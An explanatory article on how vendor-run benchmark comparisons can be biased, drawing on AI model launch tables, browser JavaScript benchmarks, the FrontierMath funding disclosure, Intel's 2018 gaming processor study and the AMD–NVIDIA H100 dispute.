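# Vendor-run benchmarks against rivals and their record of bias

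## What a vendor comparison is and why it may be biased

A vendor comparison is a test in which a company, or someone it pays, measures the company's product against rivals' products and publishes the result. Makers of processors, web browsers, graphics chips, phones and databases have published such comparisons for decades, and AI developers now include one with most major releases. The test is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Few buyers can test every product themselves, so they rely on the published numbers. These numbers may be biased because the company that publishes them has an interest in the results and makes most of the decisions that produce them.

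On November 9, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted specialists. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable "sets a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". One of the two Claude models led on 13 of the 15 lines of scores in the launch table, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). One line came from FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's change to a real open-source program is good enough for the program's maintainers to accept. Fable scored 49.1%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%.

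It is tempting to read this as "Fable is six points better at programming than Astra". Before anyone could print those figures, though, somebody had to decide:

- which coding test to show, out of the many that exist, and which version of it
- which rivals to include (OpenAI had replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within eight days)
- how long each model may reason before answering, which developers call its effort setting; Fable ran at "Xhigh" and Carbon at "Medium"
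- how many attempts each model gets, and with what tools
- whether to report the share of tasks passed or a weighted score
- what to do about missing results, since several rows had no figure for Carbon

The effort setting alone can matter a good deal. Franzen reports that when Anthropic ran Fable at its maximum effort setting, the average cost of a FrontierCode task rose to $44.70 and the score fell below the Xhigh result. The 49.1% figure is therefore one of several scores for Fable on this test, which vary with the effort setting.

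The table may still be accurate. Carbon was in limited release at the time, which may explain the gaps in its column. Eight days after the launch, the testing firm Artificial Analysis still ranked Fable 5.2 first, ahead of OpenAI's newer model, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The broad claim therefore held up on another party's measurements, though this doesn't show how far to trust a six-point lead on one line of the table.

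### Who writes the test and who runs it

Cognition, not Anthropic, wrote FrontierCode. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, and more than 20 open-source developers built the test's tasks from programs they maintain. A vendor that runs a test written by others cannot shape the questions, but it still chooses the test and the settings. Astra's score of 42.8% matches the figure in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which shows each model at its best effort setting, so the rival was treated fairly in at least that entry in the table.

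A vendor comparison is more open to bias when the vendor wrote the test or paid for it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with its new model's score of 50.0% on an earlier version of FrontierCode, "within one point of Fable 5.1" at a much lower price. Cognition chose the tasks, set the scoring rule and trained one of the models being compared. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test from outside the company, SWE-2 scored 27.3% against 55.8% for Fable 5.1, but on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 it beat Fable 5.1 by 92.8% to 91.4%. Cognition printed all of these figures in one table. Writing FrontierCode gave Cognition an opportunity to tilt the result, but that alone is not evidence that it did.

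Vendors can also submit a product to a leaderboard that someone else runs. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known example in AI, people compare answers from different models, and their votes become a rating. The vendor controls neither the questions nor the scoring, but it can still bias the results through its choice of what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some companies could test several private variants of a model on the Arena and publish only the best performer. In a simulation, trying 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points compared with no private testing. The upward bias from publishing only the highest of several results is called a selection effect.

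A single launch can mix these arrangements, so the reader has to work out which one applies to each result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and also gives results from an evaluation OpenAI built itself to test whether a model oversteps its permitted scope.

### What the numbers consist of

A rival product in such a test is called a comparator. Choosing one is not simple, because a name like "GPT-4" covers a family of models that changes over time.

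The harness is the software around an AI model during a test: its prompts, tools, memory handling, time limits, retries and scoring. The same model can score differently under two harnesses. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) gives an example from OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, OpenAI reported 88.7% for its model using a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, while the rivals' scores came from runs without such a prompt. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2% and Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so the prompt widened GPT-4o's lead from 0.4 points to 1.9.

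Many tables also carry a composite score, which combines results from several tests into one number. Composites are convenient, but they hide how models differ on individual tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the index kept by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra led overall, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, but on software engineering alone Fable 5.1 led, with 167 to GPT-6 Astra's 164. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for writing software would have picked the wrong one.

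Then there is luck. Suppose two models sit the same test of 100 true-or-false questions, and model A gets 50 right while model B gets 52. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses this example to show that B is not reliably better, even if each model would always give the same answer to the same question. The 100 questions are a sample from all the questions the test might have contained, and another sample would have suited the models differently. The standard error expresses the typical size of this chance variation in a measured score. For a test marked right or wrong, with a share p of correct answers out of n questions, it is

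√(p × (1 − p) / n)

When p is 0.5 and n is 100, this is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A two-point gap is well within that.

The error shrinks slowly, since halving it takes four times as many questions. HumanEval, a coding test that AI developers quoted for years, has only 164 questions. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is about 4 points, and Wang calculates that two such models, treated as separate measurements, must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Comparing the models question by question, and averaging several answers to each question, reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, also found that when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, the true standard error can be three times the simple estimate.

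Cognition tested SWE-2 on a version of FrontierCode with 100 tasks, so at a score near 50% a single run has a standard error of up to 5 points. Repeated runs remove only the part of that error that comes from a model answering differently each time. Cognition fairly claimed that SWE-2 was close to Fable 5.1, not ahead of it. But scores of 50.0% and 50.9% are too close to show which model is better, and they don't rule out a real difference of a few points either way. Fable 5.2 led Astra by 6.3 points on FrontierCode 2.0. Wang's rule of thumb is that the error on the difference between two models is about as large as the error on one of them. If FrontierCode 2.0 has roughly as many tasks as its predecessor, that lead is a little over one standard error for single runs, which favors Fable 5.2 but isn't conclusive.

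Testers often skip this arithmetic. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), only 16% of the 445 AI benchmarks reviewed used statistical methods when comparing models. Miller, who works at Anthropic, says the industry has a "highest number is best" mentality and puts the top score in bold.

### Four explanations for a misleading result

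A vendor comparison can mislead for at least four different reasons, and each calls for a different response. People tend to call them all "cheating".

Chance error is the most innocent. It favours nobody in particular, until a vendor runs the test several times and keeps the best result.

A series of defensible choices that all happen to favour one side is probably much more common. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 using the scores OpenAI had published a year earlier. These were official figures, and Anthropic added a footnote saying that Microsoft researchers had reported higher ones. Chan looked at the Microsoft team's code and found that the higher figures came from GPT-4 Turbo, the newer version that customers were by then using. It beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results. Anthropic had a reason for its choice,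 as vendors usually do. But five such choices, each worth one point in the vendor's favour, can produce a five-point lead even if every statement in the document is true.

Independent testers face the same choices as vendors. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the series, had safeguards that passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so testers had to decide whether to count the weaker model's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis counted them, while the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Neither policy is obviously correct, but an independent tester has no reason to settle every such question in favour of the same product.

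Benchmark-specific tuning means changes that raise a product's score on a test without a matching gain in ordinary use. Anyone who repeats the test will get the same score, but it no longer reflects ordinary performance as readers assume. In AI, this can happen by accident when the benchmark's questions or answers end up in the model's training data, which is called contamination.

False reporting is publishing a number that the described test did not produce. Chan thinks outright fraud is rare and specific claims about benchmark scores are "almost always correct", even where the headline above them misleads. That is one evaluator's judgement from 2024, not a count, but it suggests that a sceptical reader will usually learn more by examining how the vendor got 49.1% than by checking whether it did.

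Rerunning a benchmark helps show why a vendor's product scored well. If the high score was due to chance, repeated runs will scatter around a lower figure. If it was due to favourable settings, the score will hold under those settings and drop under others. If the product was tuned to the test, it will keep its score on the original questions but do worse on new ones of the same kind. Only a falsely reported score will fall short under the exact conditions the vendor described by more than chance can explain.

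### Inflated scores and changed rankings

If every vendor inflated its score by five points, all the scores would be wrong but the ranking would still be right. This would not hurt someone choosing between products, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether a model's code is good enough to accept without review, because that depends on the score itself. Whether the scores are inflated and whether the best product won are therefore separate questions, and evidence on one may be of little help in answering the other.

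Inflated scores distort a ranking when some models' scores are inflated more than others. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) looked at two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, which would be expected to rank models in much the same order. The rankings differed noticeably when the models were tested directly, but agreed much better once every model had received the same kind of preparation for the task. Part of the original order seems to have reflected how familiar each model already was with that sort of question.

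Vendors advertise the top few places in a ranking, but those places are the least stable. *AI Cartography* (2026) re-ranked models on a large leaderboard after statistically separating general ability from noise. The overall order mostly held, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean no change), and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

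Rankings can also change without any inflation. Cognition's own SWE-2 ranked third of eight models on FrontierCode 1.1, with 50.0%, but sixth on the harder version 2.0, with 23.9%. Cognition built SWE-2 by further training another company's model, Kimi K3, which fell by almost the same amount, from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old test and 6.2 on the new one, so the gain from Cognition's training carried over. This suggests that SWE-2 dropped in the ranking because the harder tasks suited some other models better, not because Cognition had tuned it to the old test.

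### What a vendor stands to gain and lose

Developers benefit from winning these comparisons. People use launch figures to decide which developer is ahead and which model to buy, as Chan observes, and the press repeats them. A win can also affect more than sales. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how one neural network's win on the ImageNet picture-classification benchmark in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom.

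A vendor can also bias a comparison without intending to. Its engineers know which settings suit their own product and notice at once when its score looks too low. They lack this knowledge of a rival's product, and a disappointing score for the rival gives them little reason to look for a mistake. Rivals' products also change. Chan notes that OpenAI often updated its models quietly and without new benchmark figures, which left even researchers at other labs unsure what to compare against. A vendor's knowledge of its own product is also useful, since nobody is better placed to show what the product can do when set up properly.

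The risk of being caught gives vendors a reason to avoid such bias. Once a model is on sale, any competitor or testing firm can run it, and if a vendor's figures keep failing these checks, buyers will discount its later ones. Cognition has another reason to be careful, because it also sells access to rivals' models. According to a testimonial on OpenAI's launch page, GPT-6 Astra would be available in Devin from the first day. A test biased towards SWE-2 would mislead Cognition about which models to offer its own customers, which may be part of why it published the ranking in which SWE-2 came sixth. The risk of being caught deters false numbers, which a rerun can expose, much more than it deters a favourable choice of test or comparator, which the vendor can always explain.

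A vendor makes those choices in a rough order. It picks or writes a test, then picks the rival products and sets them up. It may tune its own product to the test, perhaps long before the launch. It fixes the harness, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Once it has results, it decides which version of the product and which score to publish, then how to average the figures and draw the chart, and whether to revise either later. The early decisions are the hardest to see from outside. A careful vendor will put the effort setting in a footnote, but hardly any vendor lists the tests it considered and left out.

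## Choosing or writing the test

A vendor can create a lead without altering any scores by leaving out tests. Suppose two products are equally good on average across ten tests, but each has its own strengths, so the gaps between their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. If one vendor publishes only the five tests that suit its product best, it will show an average lead of about 2.2 points. With the best three tests, the lead is about 3.2 points. This is a selection effect, as on Chatbot Arena, but it is harder to catch because the gaps are real. Anyone who independently reruns the published tests will confirm the gaps, and would need the missing tests to see that the products are equal.

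A vendor that writes the test has even more control, because it also picks the tasks. The public record of this is unusually good for web browsers. From 2007 onwards, Apple, Google and Mozilla each published browser speed tests, and their engineers argued about them openly.

### Three browser makers and their tests

These tests measured how fast a browser's JavaScript engine runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages.

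Apple's WebKit team, which makes the engine behind the Safari browser, released SunSpider in December 2007. It timed the core JavaScript language on code gathered from around the web, and left out the DOM, the interface through which a program changes what appears on a page. WebKit's *Announcing SunSpider 0.9* gave no scores for rivals and said the current Safari was not the fastest engine the team had tried. So SunSpider did not rank Safari first at launch, probably because Apple had written the test for its own engineers. WebKit's *Announcing SunSpider 1.0* describes it as a blueprint of operations that the engine ought to make fast and couldn't yet. Such a test covers its author's weak spots at first, but it favors the author once they have been fixed. About five years later, Safari's time had fallen from 9,206 milliseconds to around 250, partly because computers had become faster.

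Google's test more obviously matched its browser. In Chromium Blog's *Google Chrome's Need for Speed* (2008), the engineer Lars Bak introduced Chrome's new engine, V8, and a suite of five programs for measuring it. Bak wrote that the suite reflected "the kind of code we want to run fast", meaning object-based programs that look up object properties very often. The same post lists faster property access among V8's main design features.

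Within about a day, Resig's *JavaScript Performance Rundown* compared the browsers on three suites. Chrome won by a huge margin on Google's suite. It was also the fastest browser in the main chart for SunSpider, but an experimental Firefox engine beat it in a separate run by Mozilla's Brendan Eich. The third suite was Mozilla's Dromaeo, which Resig was developing and which also tested the DOM. The latest Safari finished ahead of Chrome on Dromaeo, with Mozilla's own Firefox behind both. Resig attributed part of Chrome's margin on Google's suite to the suite's heavy use of functions that call themselves. The experimental Firefox engine ran such code about ten times slower than Chrome's V8 engine because Mozilla had not yet optimised it.

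Mozilla published a test called Kraken in September 2010. Sayre, in *Release the Kraken*, said that it focused on realistic work and on applications that were still too slow to run in a browser. The announcement compared Firefox only with itself, reporting that version 4 was more than 2.5 times as fast as version 3.6. Some months later Linux Foundation's *Crunching the Numbers* gave results for three browsers on one laptop:

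| Test and its author | Firefox 4 beta | Chrome 10 | Opera 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SunSpider, Apple (milliseconds, lower is better) | 296.3 | 362.4 | 358.6 |
| V8 suite, Google (score, higher is better) | 3,928 | 4,637 | 3,496 |
| Kraken, Mozilla (milliseconds, lower is better) | 6,040.9 | 14,514.0 | 12,244.5 |

Chrome was 18% ahead of Firefox on Google's test, while Firefox was 2.4 times as fast as Chrome on Mozilla's. Opera, whose maker had written none of the tests, didn't win any. SunSpider is the most useful row here because Apple, which wrote it, had no browser in the comparison. It put Firefox ahead by about a fifth. The margins also depended on the machine and the exact browser versions. In *Web Browser Grand Prix 4*, Tom's Hardware found that Chrome scored more than twice as high as the finished Firefox 4 on Google's suite, and wondered whether the test was "a ringer".

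None of this proves that Mozilla or Google rigged anything. An engineer writing for Mozilla admitted that all the browser makers tuned heavily for SunSpider and the V8 suite, but was surprised that a new Firefox beta had gained most on Kraken, which had only just come out. This suggests that Kraken happened to suit Firefox's new engine. A team tends to write tests about the problems it is already working on, so it often does well on them without planning to.

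Vendors also look harder for faults in the tests they lose. In May 2011, Belshe announced in *Updating JavaScript Benchmarks for Modern Browsers* that Google had modified SunSpider to run each test 50 times in a row. The argument was sound, because many of the tests now finished in a few milliseconds, too little time to separate the browsers. The change also gave engines more chance to optimise the repeated code. Belshe wrote that the results now began to reflect "Chrome's true performance", and Chrome was more than 30% faster on the suite overall. Chrome had come last of the three browsers in the Linux Foundation's figures for the ordinary version.

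### Internet Explorer 9 and the skipped loop

In late 2010 Mozilla's Rob Sayre noticed that a preview of Microsoft's Internet Explorer 9 ran one SunSpider test, math-cordic, at least ten times faster than any other browser. He then made small changes to the test that should hardly have affected its speed. According to SlashGear's *IE9 SunSpider Oddness Prompts Microsoft Benchmark-Gaming Rumors*, Internet Explorer took 1 millisecond on the original and about 20 times as long on the altered versions. It looked as if Microsoft had built the browser to recognise the test.

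Microsoft denied this in *HTML5, and Real World Site Performance*. Math-cordic runs a long loop to approximate a sine and a cosine, but never uses the result. Many compilers remove code that has no effect, a technique called dead code elimination, and Microsoft said its engine had done the same. Sayre replied, in a post quoted by LiveSide, that the engine did not remove slower operations such as multiplication and division. The operations it did analyse were the ones in math-cordic.

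Microsoft was right that the main function of math-cordic was dead code. Stachowiak (2011) reported this in *SunSpider* in July 2011, and WebKit changed the function. Microsoft also had a plausible reason to keep its technique narrow, since searching a page's code for dead parts can slow the page down. But this doesn't explain why the narrow version fitted math-cordic so well. Most likely, Microsoft's engineers built a genuine optimisation and used SunSpider to decide how far to take it. Whatever their intention, the 1-millisecond result was useless to a buyer, because it compared a browser that skipped the calculation with browsers that did it.

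In the post, Microsoft also called tests like SunSpider "at best not very useful, and at worst misleading", next to a SunSpider chart on which Internet Explorer's position had changed. Microsoft recommended realistic demonstrations instead and directed readers to its own site for them. Several of these relied on graphics hardware, which Microsoft had worked hard to exploit, and Internet Explorer 9 beat Chrome and Firefox on them.

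### Google's Octane, from launch to retirement

Google expanded its V8 suite in August 2012 and renamed it Octane. The five new tests came from well-known web applications and code libraries, according to Chromium Blog's *Octane* (2012). Using real programs ought to limit a test author's freedom, but the author must still choose which version of each to use.

Mozilla's *No Single Benchmark for the Web* showed that the winner in two of the five new tests in Google's Octane depended on which JavaScript conversion of a physics library was used. Programmers had converted Box2D, a physics library for games, in several ways. Chrome was 1.6 times as fast as Firefox on the conversion Google chose, but three times slower on another. With Bullet, a second physics library, Chrome was 1.5 times faster on Google's choice and 1.5 times slower on the alternative. These results come from one laptop and don't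 settle which browser led on the whole suite.

The Mozilla engineer who ran these comparisons also had a stake, as a developer of Emscripten, the tool behind both alternatives. The engineer thought it far more likely that Google had picked its versions first and then worked to make Chrome fast on them, and didn't accuse Google of picking versions that Chrome already ran well. That is a reasonable way to improve a browser, but it still makes Octane a poor test for comparing Chrome with Firefox.

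Google stopped recommending Octane in 2017. By 2015, according to V8's *Retiring Octane*, most browsers had already made the large improvements that the test encouraged, and higher scores were bringing very little benefit on real pages. Engines could also score higher by inlining aggressively (copying a function's code into the place that calls it), but this increased memory use and compilation time in ordinary programs. Another change, to a common operator, slowed applications on Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers.

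The Box2D test that Mozilla had criticised also contained a bug. An engine that exploited it could score about 15% higher, with no gain outside the test. Engineers at other companies had noticed that Octane seemed to penalise lazy parsing, which makes most websites load faster by postponing work on code they may never use.

Google's post gives no ranking, so it can't rule out that the company retired the test because it had stopped winning. But the post does report that scores had levelled off across most engines, and it gives specific examples of damage to Google's own product, which a company looking for an excuse would be unlikely to volunteer.

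### JetStream and the move to shared control

Apple's next suite, JetStream, appeared in 2014 and combined tests from SunSpider and Octane with new ones based on programs translated from C and C++. WebKit's *Introducing the JetStream Benchmark Suite* published no rival's score, so it named no leader. Apple wanted a single number "representative of WebKit's future direction", which again describes a target for its own engineers. The post praised another test, JSBench, for measuring code from popular websites, but observed that WebKit already did very well on it. A company choosing tests for marketing would have promoted JSBench for that reason. A writer on Mozilla's blog called JetStream a rehash of older tests with some terrible ones added.

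By the second version, in 2019, Apple was publishing a comparison with rival browsers. WebKit's *Introducing the JetStream 2 Benchmark Suite* reported that Safari 12.1 was 8% faster than Chrome and 68% faster than Firefox, averaged over five runs on a MacBook Pro. It also reported that Safari 12.1 was 9% faster than the previous Safari, and credited its engineers' work on the new suite. These figures imply that without the improvement Apple made before the suite came out, Safari would have been about 1% behind Chrome. Rivals did have some access, since many of the component tests were already public, and a head start of that size can't explain the gap to Firefox. But a vendor that writes a test can prepare for it before anyone else sees the final form, and disclosing the hardware doesn't reveal that advantage.

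The browser makers later began to write their tests together. Apple released Speedometer, which times simulated user actions in small web applications, in 2014 and worked with Google on the second version. Apple, Google and Mozilla then developed version 3.0 under joint control and released it in 2024. WebKit's *Speedometer 3.0* explains that the group chose which programming frameworks to include based on how many websites used them and how often developers downloaded them. This leaves less room for the kind of choice that Mozilla had questioned in Octane.

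Engadget's *Google, Apple and Mozilla team up to build a better browser benchmark* reports that a significant change to Speedometer proposed by one of the three companies needs the approval of the other two. A smaller change needs the approval of one of them, and any reviewer can approve a trivial one. Speedometer's governance policy allows only projects with their own widely distributed browser engine to take part as browser projects, so a browser built on someone else's engine gets no vote of its own.

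The three companies released JetStream 3 in March 2026 on similar terms. Google's *JetStream 3* says the companies added a new test only when everyone agreed it was valuable and representative. They also merged the old SunSpider tests into a single item to reduce their weight. Apple's WebKit launch post, *Introducing the JetStream 3 Benchmark Suite*, compared Safari only with an earlier Safari, which it beat by about 10%. Joint control gives each company a veto over tests that favour a rival, but it does less to stop all three from tuning their browsers to the agreed tests.

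### What AI developers choose to show

AI developers have far more tests to choose from than browser makers did, and no common suite. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned when announcing 139 model releases during 2025, and found 231. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most widely used, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the releases, and the fifteenth most widely used appeared in 16%.

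The 63.2% figure has limits. The releases include models that produce images, audio or video, and a test for one kind of model may not apply to a rival's product. The researchers also looked only at announcements, not the longer technical documents where developers often report more results. Most importantly, they did not record who would have won on the tests that a developer left out. Their count shows that two launch tables rarely overlap much and that developers have plenty of room to pick favourable tests, but it can't show how often they do so.

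Across the 231 benchmarks in the same data, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. This suggests that industry's share is growing, though the data cover only one year of announcements, and some of the newest company tests may disappear before anyone uses them twice. "Industry" also includes companies that sell no AI models. More tellingly, developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they then reported their own models' results. OpenAI alone had highlighted ten of its own, and slightly more than half of the 36 dated from 2025.

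Developers also choose how to categorise a test. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, yet only 53.7% of the releases that used it listed it under coding. Others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI once listed it under "cost-efficient intelligence". A benchmark's quality seems to have little effect on its popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam in release announcements came after the report.

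### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A test written by an independent author offers some protection against bias, provided that readers know who paid for it. Epoch AI published its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI had funded the work, but Epoch disclosed this only in December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record FrontierMath score. Some mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark had not known of OpenAI's role.

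Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied to the criticism in January 2025, saying that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about the partnership. OpenAI's contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it until around the o3 launch. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but had verbally agreed not to train its models on them. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was holding back the solutions to 50 so that it could check results independently.

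There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, and holding back some solutions was a sensible safeguard. A verbal promise is still weak protection, because no outsider can check it. Access would also have helped OpenAI even if it kept its word. It could have tested its unreleased models on the problems, seen which kinds of mathematics they failed at, and worked on those. A rival without the problems could not do this. Apple had a similar advantage with JetStream 2, but it was publicly known that Apple had written that test.

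### Tests that their own authors lost

Vendors don't always win the tests they write, so authorship alone is not a reason to ignore a result. Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam on November 24, 2026. The exam asks easy questions repeatedly and gives credit only if the model answers correctly every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with perfect consistency on 92.4% of the groups of easy questions. Another OpenAI model came second, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third.

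Google could have hidden its rival's lead by choosing a looser scoring rule. When a model needed only one correct answer across its attempts, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%, practically a tie. Google published the stricter rule instead. That counts in its favour, although third place among roughly eighteen models isn't very embarrassing, and a company may gain credibility by publishing a test it loses.

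SunSpider and Dromaeo did not rank their developers' browsers first either, and Cognition's SWE-2 came only sixth on FrontierCode 2.0. In contrast, Google released the V8 suite with its new browser, and Apple used JetStream 2 to present a new Safari. These are only a few cases, but they suggest more caution about a test that arrives with the product it favours.

### How to spot a chosen test

Readers can compare a vendor's new launch table with its previous one to see which benchmarks have disappeared. The vendor may have a good reason for dropping a test, such as the best models all scoring close to full marks or somebody finding errors in the answer key. It can state that reason, as Google did with Octane. If it gives none, readers can look for the new model's score on an independent leaderboard. Dropping a test on which a rival now leads is much better evidence of selection than dropping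 one on which every model scores 98%.

A vendor can also bias a comparison by reporting only an older version of a test. If Cognition had left Terminal-Bench 4 out of its table and kept only the older version, on which SWE-2 narrowly won, every remaining figure would still have been correct.

A test that no rival reports deserves a closer look, but the 63.2% figure suggests this is too common to prove much by itself. It matters more when the vendor also wrote the test, keeps the tasks private and ran the rivals' products itself, because nobody else can then check the result. The best remedy is a second test of the same skill by someone with no competing product. If the lead disappears there, as Chrome's did on another version of Box2D, the vendor's result may still be true of the tasks it chose, but it is not a good guide to the skill in general.

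Undisclosed funding is the hardest sign to find. The first place to look is the acknowledgements in the benchmark's paper, including earlier and later versions, because Epoch added its disclosure after publication. A paper that mentions no sponsor may still have one, as FrontierMath's early readers discovered. Before an expensive decision, it is worth asking the benchmark's authors who paid for it, who owns the questions, and which developers could see the questions or answers before the scores came out.

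## Choosing the rivals and setting them up

After picking a test, a vendor must choose a rival product, get it running and decide when the setup is good enough. Its engineers know their own product far better than the rival's, and they tend to test the rival on default settings or in an older version, or to use a score that somebody else published. This unequal treatment can create a lead between products that are equally good. Suppose two databases run equally fast when an expert configures them, and each reaches 80% of that speed on its default settings. A vendor that expertly configures its own database and leaves the rival's on the defaults will measure a 25% lead.

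A results table rarely shows how much work went into setting up each product. The best evidence comes from disputes in which someone repeated the test with the rival's product set up differently, because the change in the lead shows roughly how much the setup affected the result.

### Intel's processor test and the missing cores

In October 2018 Intel paid the testing firm Principled Technologies to compare its new Core i9-9900K with other processors on 19 games. In the first results, published on October 8, Intel's chip was "up to 50 percent faster" than AMD's Ryzen 7 2700X, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Principled Technologies*.

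Reviewers then found that the firm had run AMD's 2700X in Game Mode, which turns off half of a processor's cores, the units that do the computing. The chip had therefore competed with four of its eight cores. Tom's Hardware's *Principled Technologies Retesting Ryzen Amid 9th Gen Core Controversy* explains that AMD designed the mode for its much larger Threadripper processors, not for mainstream chips like the 2700X. According to PCGamesN, the testers had followed AMD's advice for Threadripper and left the mode on for the 2700X "for consistency".

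The firm apologised and published results for both Game Mode and the default Creator Mode on October 12. The updated version of Principled Technologies' *PC gaming processor study* (2018) includes these results, in frames per second (higher is better):

| Game | Intel i9-9900K | AMD 2700X, Game Mode | AMD 2700X, Creator Mode | AMD Threadripper 2990WX, Game Mode | AMD Threadripper 2990WX, Creator Mode |
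|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashes of the Singularity | 55.8 | 35.5 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 41.7 |
| Gears of War 4 | 189.2 | 129.2 | 151.5 | 141.8 | 129.7 |
| Counter-Strike | 442.4 | 295.9 | 298.1 | 284.0 | 277.1 |
| Far Cry 5 | 135.0 | 103.0 | 113.0 | 109.0 | 45.0 |
| War Thunder | 149.3 | 128.0 | 118.1 | 116.6 | 51.0 |

Based on one result from each of the 19 games, Intel's average lead over the 2700X was 23.5% in Game Mode and 15.6% in Creator Mode. The wrong setting, Game Mode, had inflated the lead by about half. Intel still won all 19 games and said the new results continued to show that the i9-9900K was the best gaming processor, as Tom's Hardware's *Principled Technologies Releases Updated Test Results* reports. But Intel's chip was also more expensive, as HotHardware's *Flawed Benchmark Update Shows Pricey Intel Core i9-9900K Much Closer To AMD* stressed, so buyers deciding whether to pay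 more needed to know the size of the lead.

The "up to 50 percent" claim hardly needed correcting, because the mode made almost no difference in Counter-Strike, where Intel still led by 48.4%. A maximum over 19 games depends on one unusual game, so it can stay almost the same while the average lead drops by a third.

The table also shows that testing all of AMD's chips in the same mode for consistency would have handicapped at least one of them. Creator Mode helped the 2700X in most games, but it cut the 32-core Threadripper's frame rate in Far Cry 5 from 109 frames per second to 45. Even the 2700X ran War Thunder more slowly in its default mode.

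Reviewers also complained about the cooling and the memory. The 2700X ran with AMD's boxed cooler, while every other chip got a more capable one from Noctua. The testers said they did this because the other chips came without coolers. They kept this arrangement in the update, so its figures can't be used to measure any effect on AMD's results. The memory complaint was weaker. The original notes seemed to describe overclocked memory on Intel's systems only, but the updated report shows that AMD's systems ran their memory faster, at 2,933 MHz against 2,666. TechPowerUp still objected that the choice of memory modules had forced AMD's board to use looser timings. However, the main timings in the updated report are nearly identical, with one delay of 16 clock cycles on AMD's systems and 15 on Intel's.

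### AMD, NVIDIA and the software on the H100

AMD launched the MI300X, a chip for running AI models, on December 6, 2023, and compared it with NVIDIA's H100, released the year before. AMD claimed that a server with eight MI300Xs was up to 40% faster than one with eight H100s at running Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fires Back At AMD, Claims H100 AI GPU Delivers 47% Faster*. AMD tested the H100 with vLLM, an open-source program that runs language models on both companies' chips.

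NVIDIA objected that AMD had not used TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own program for this job. It wrote that the H100, "if benchmarked properly, is 2x faster", but didn't make clear what it was faster than, and many readers will have taken it to mean AMD's chip. Wccftech's headline put the H100's lead over the MI300X at 47%. The two numbers are consistent only if "2x" compares the H100 with AMD's own run of the H100, since 2 divided by AMD's claimed speedup of 1.4 is about 1.43. NVIDIA estimated the MI300X's speed without testing one, by measuring the H100 with vLLM and applying the speedup AMD had claimed.

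On December 15, AMD (2023) replied with new measurements for a single request at a time. It reported that the MI300X was now:

- 2.1 times as fast as the H100 when both used vLLM
- 1.3 times as fast when the H100 used TensorRT-LLM
- "comparable" when the H100 used both TensorRT-LLM and FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, which is faster but less precise

By these ratios, changing only the program made the H100 about 1.6 times as fast (2.1 divided by 1.3), which is more than the whole lead AMD had announced at launch. The shorter number format gave a further speedup of up to about 1.3 times, and the two changes together make the H100 roughly twice as fast, which matches NVIDIA's figure. The companies therefore largely agreed on how fast an H100 could go but disagreed about which H100 setup AMD should have tested.

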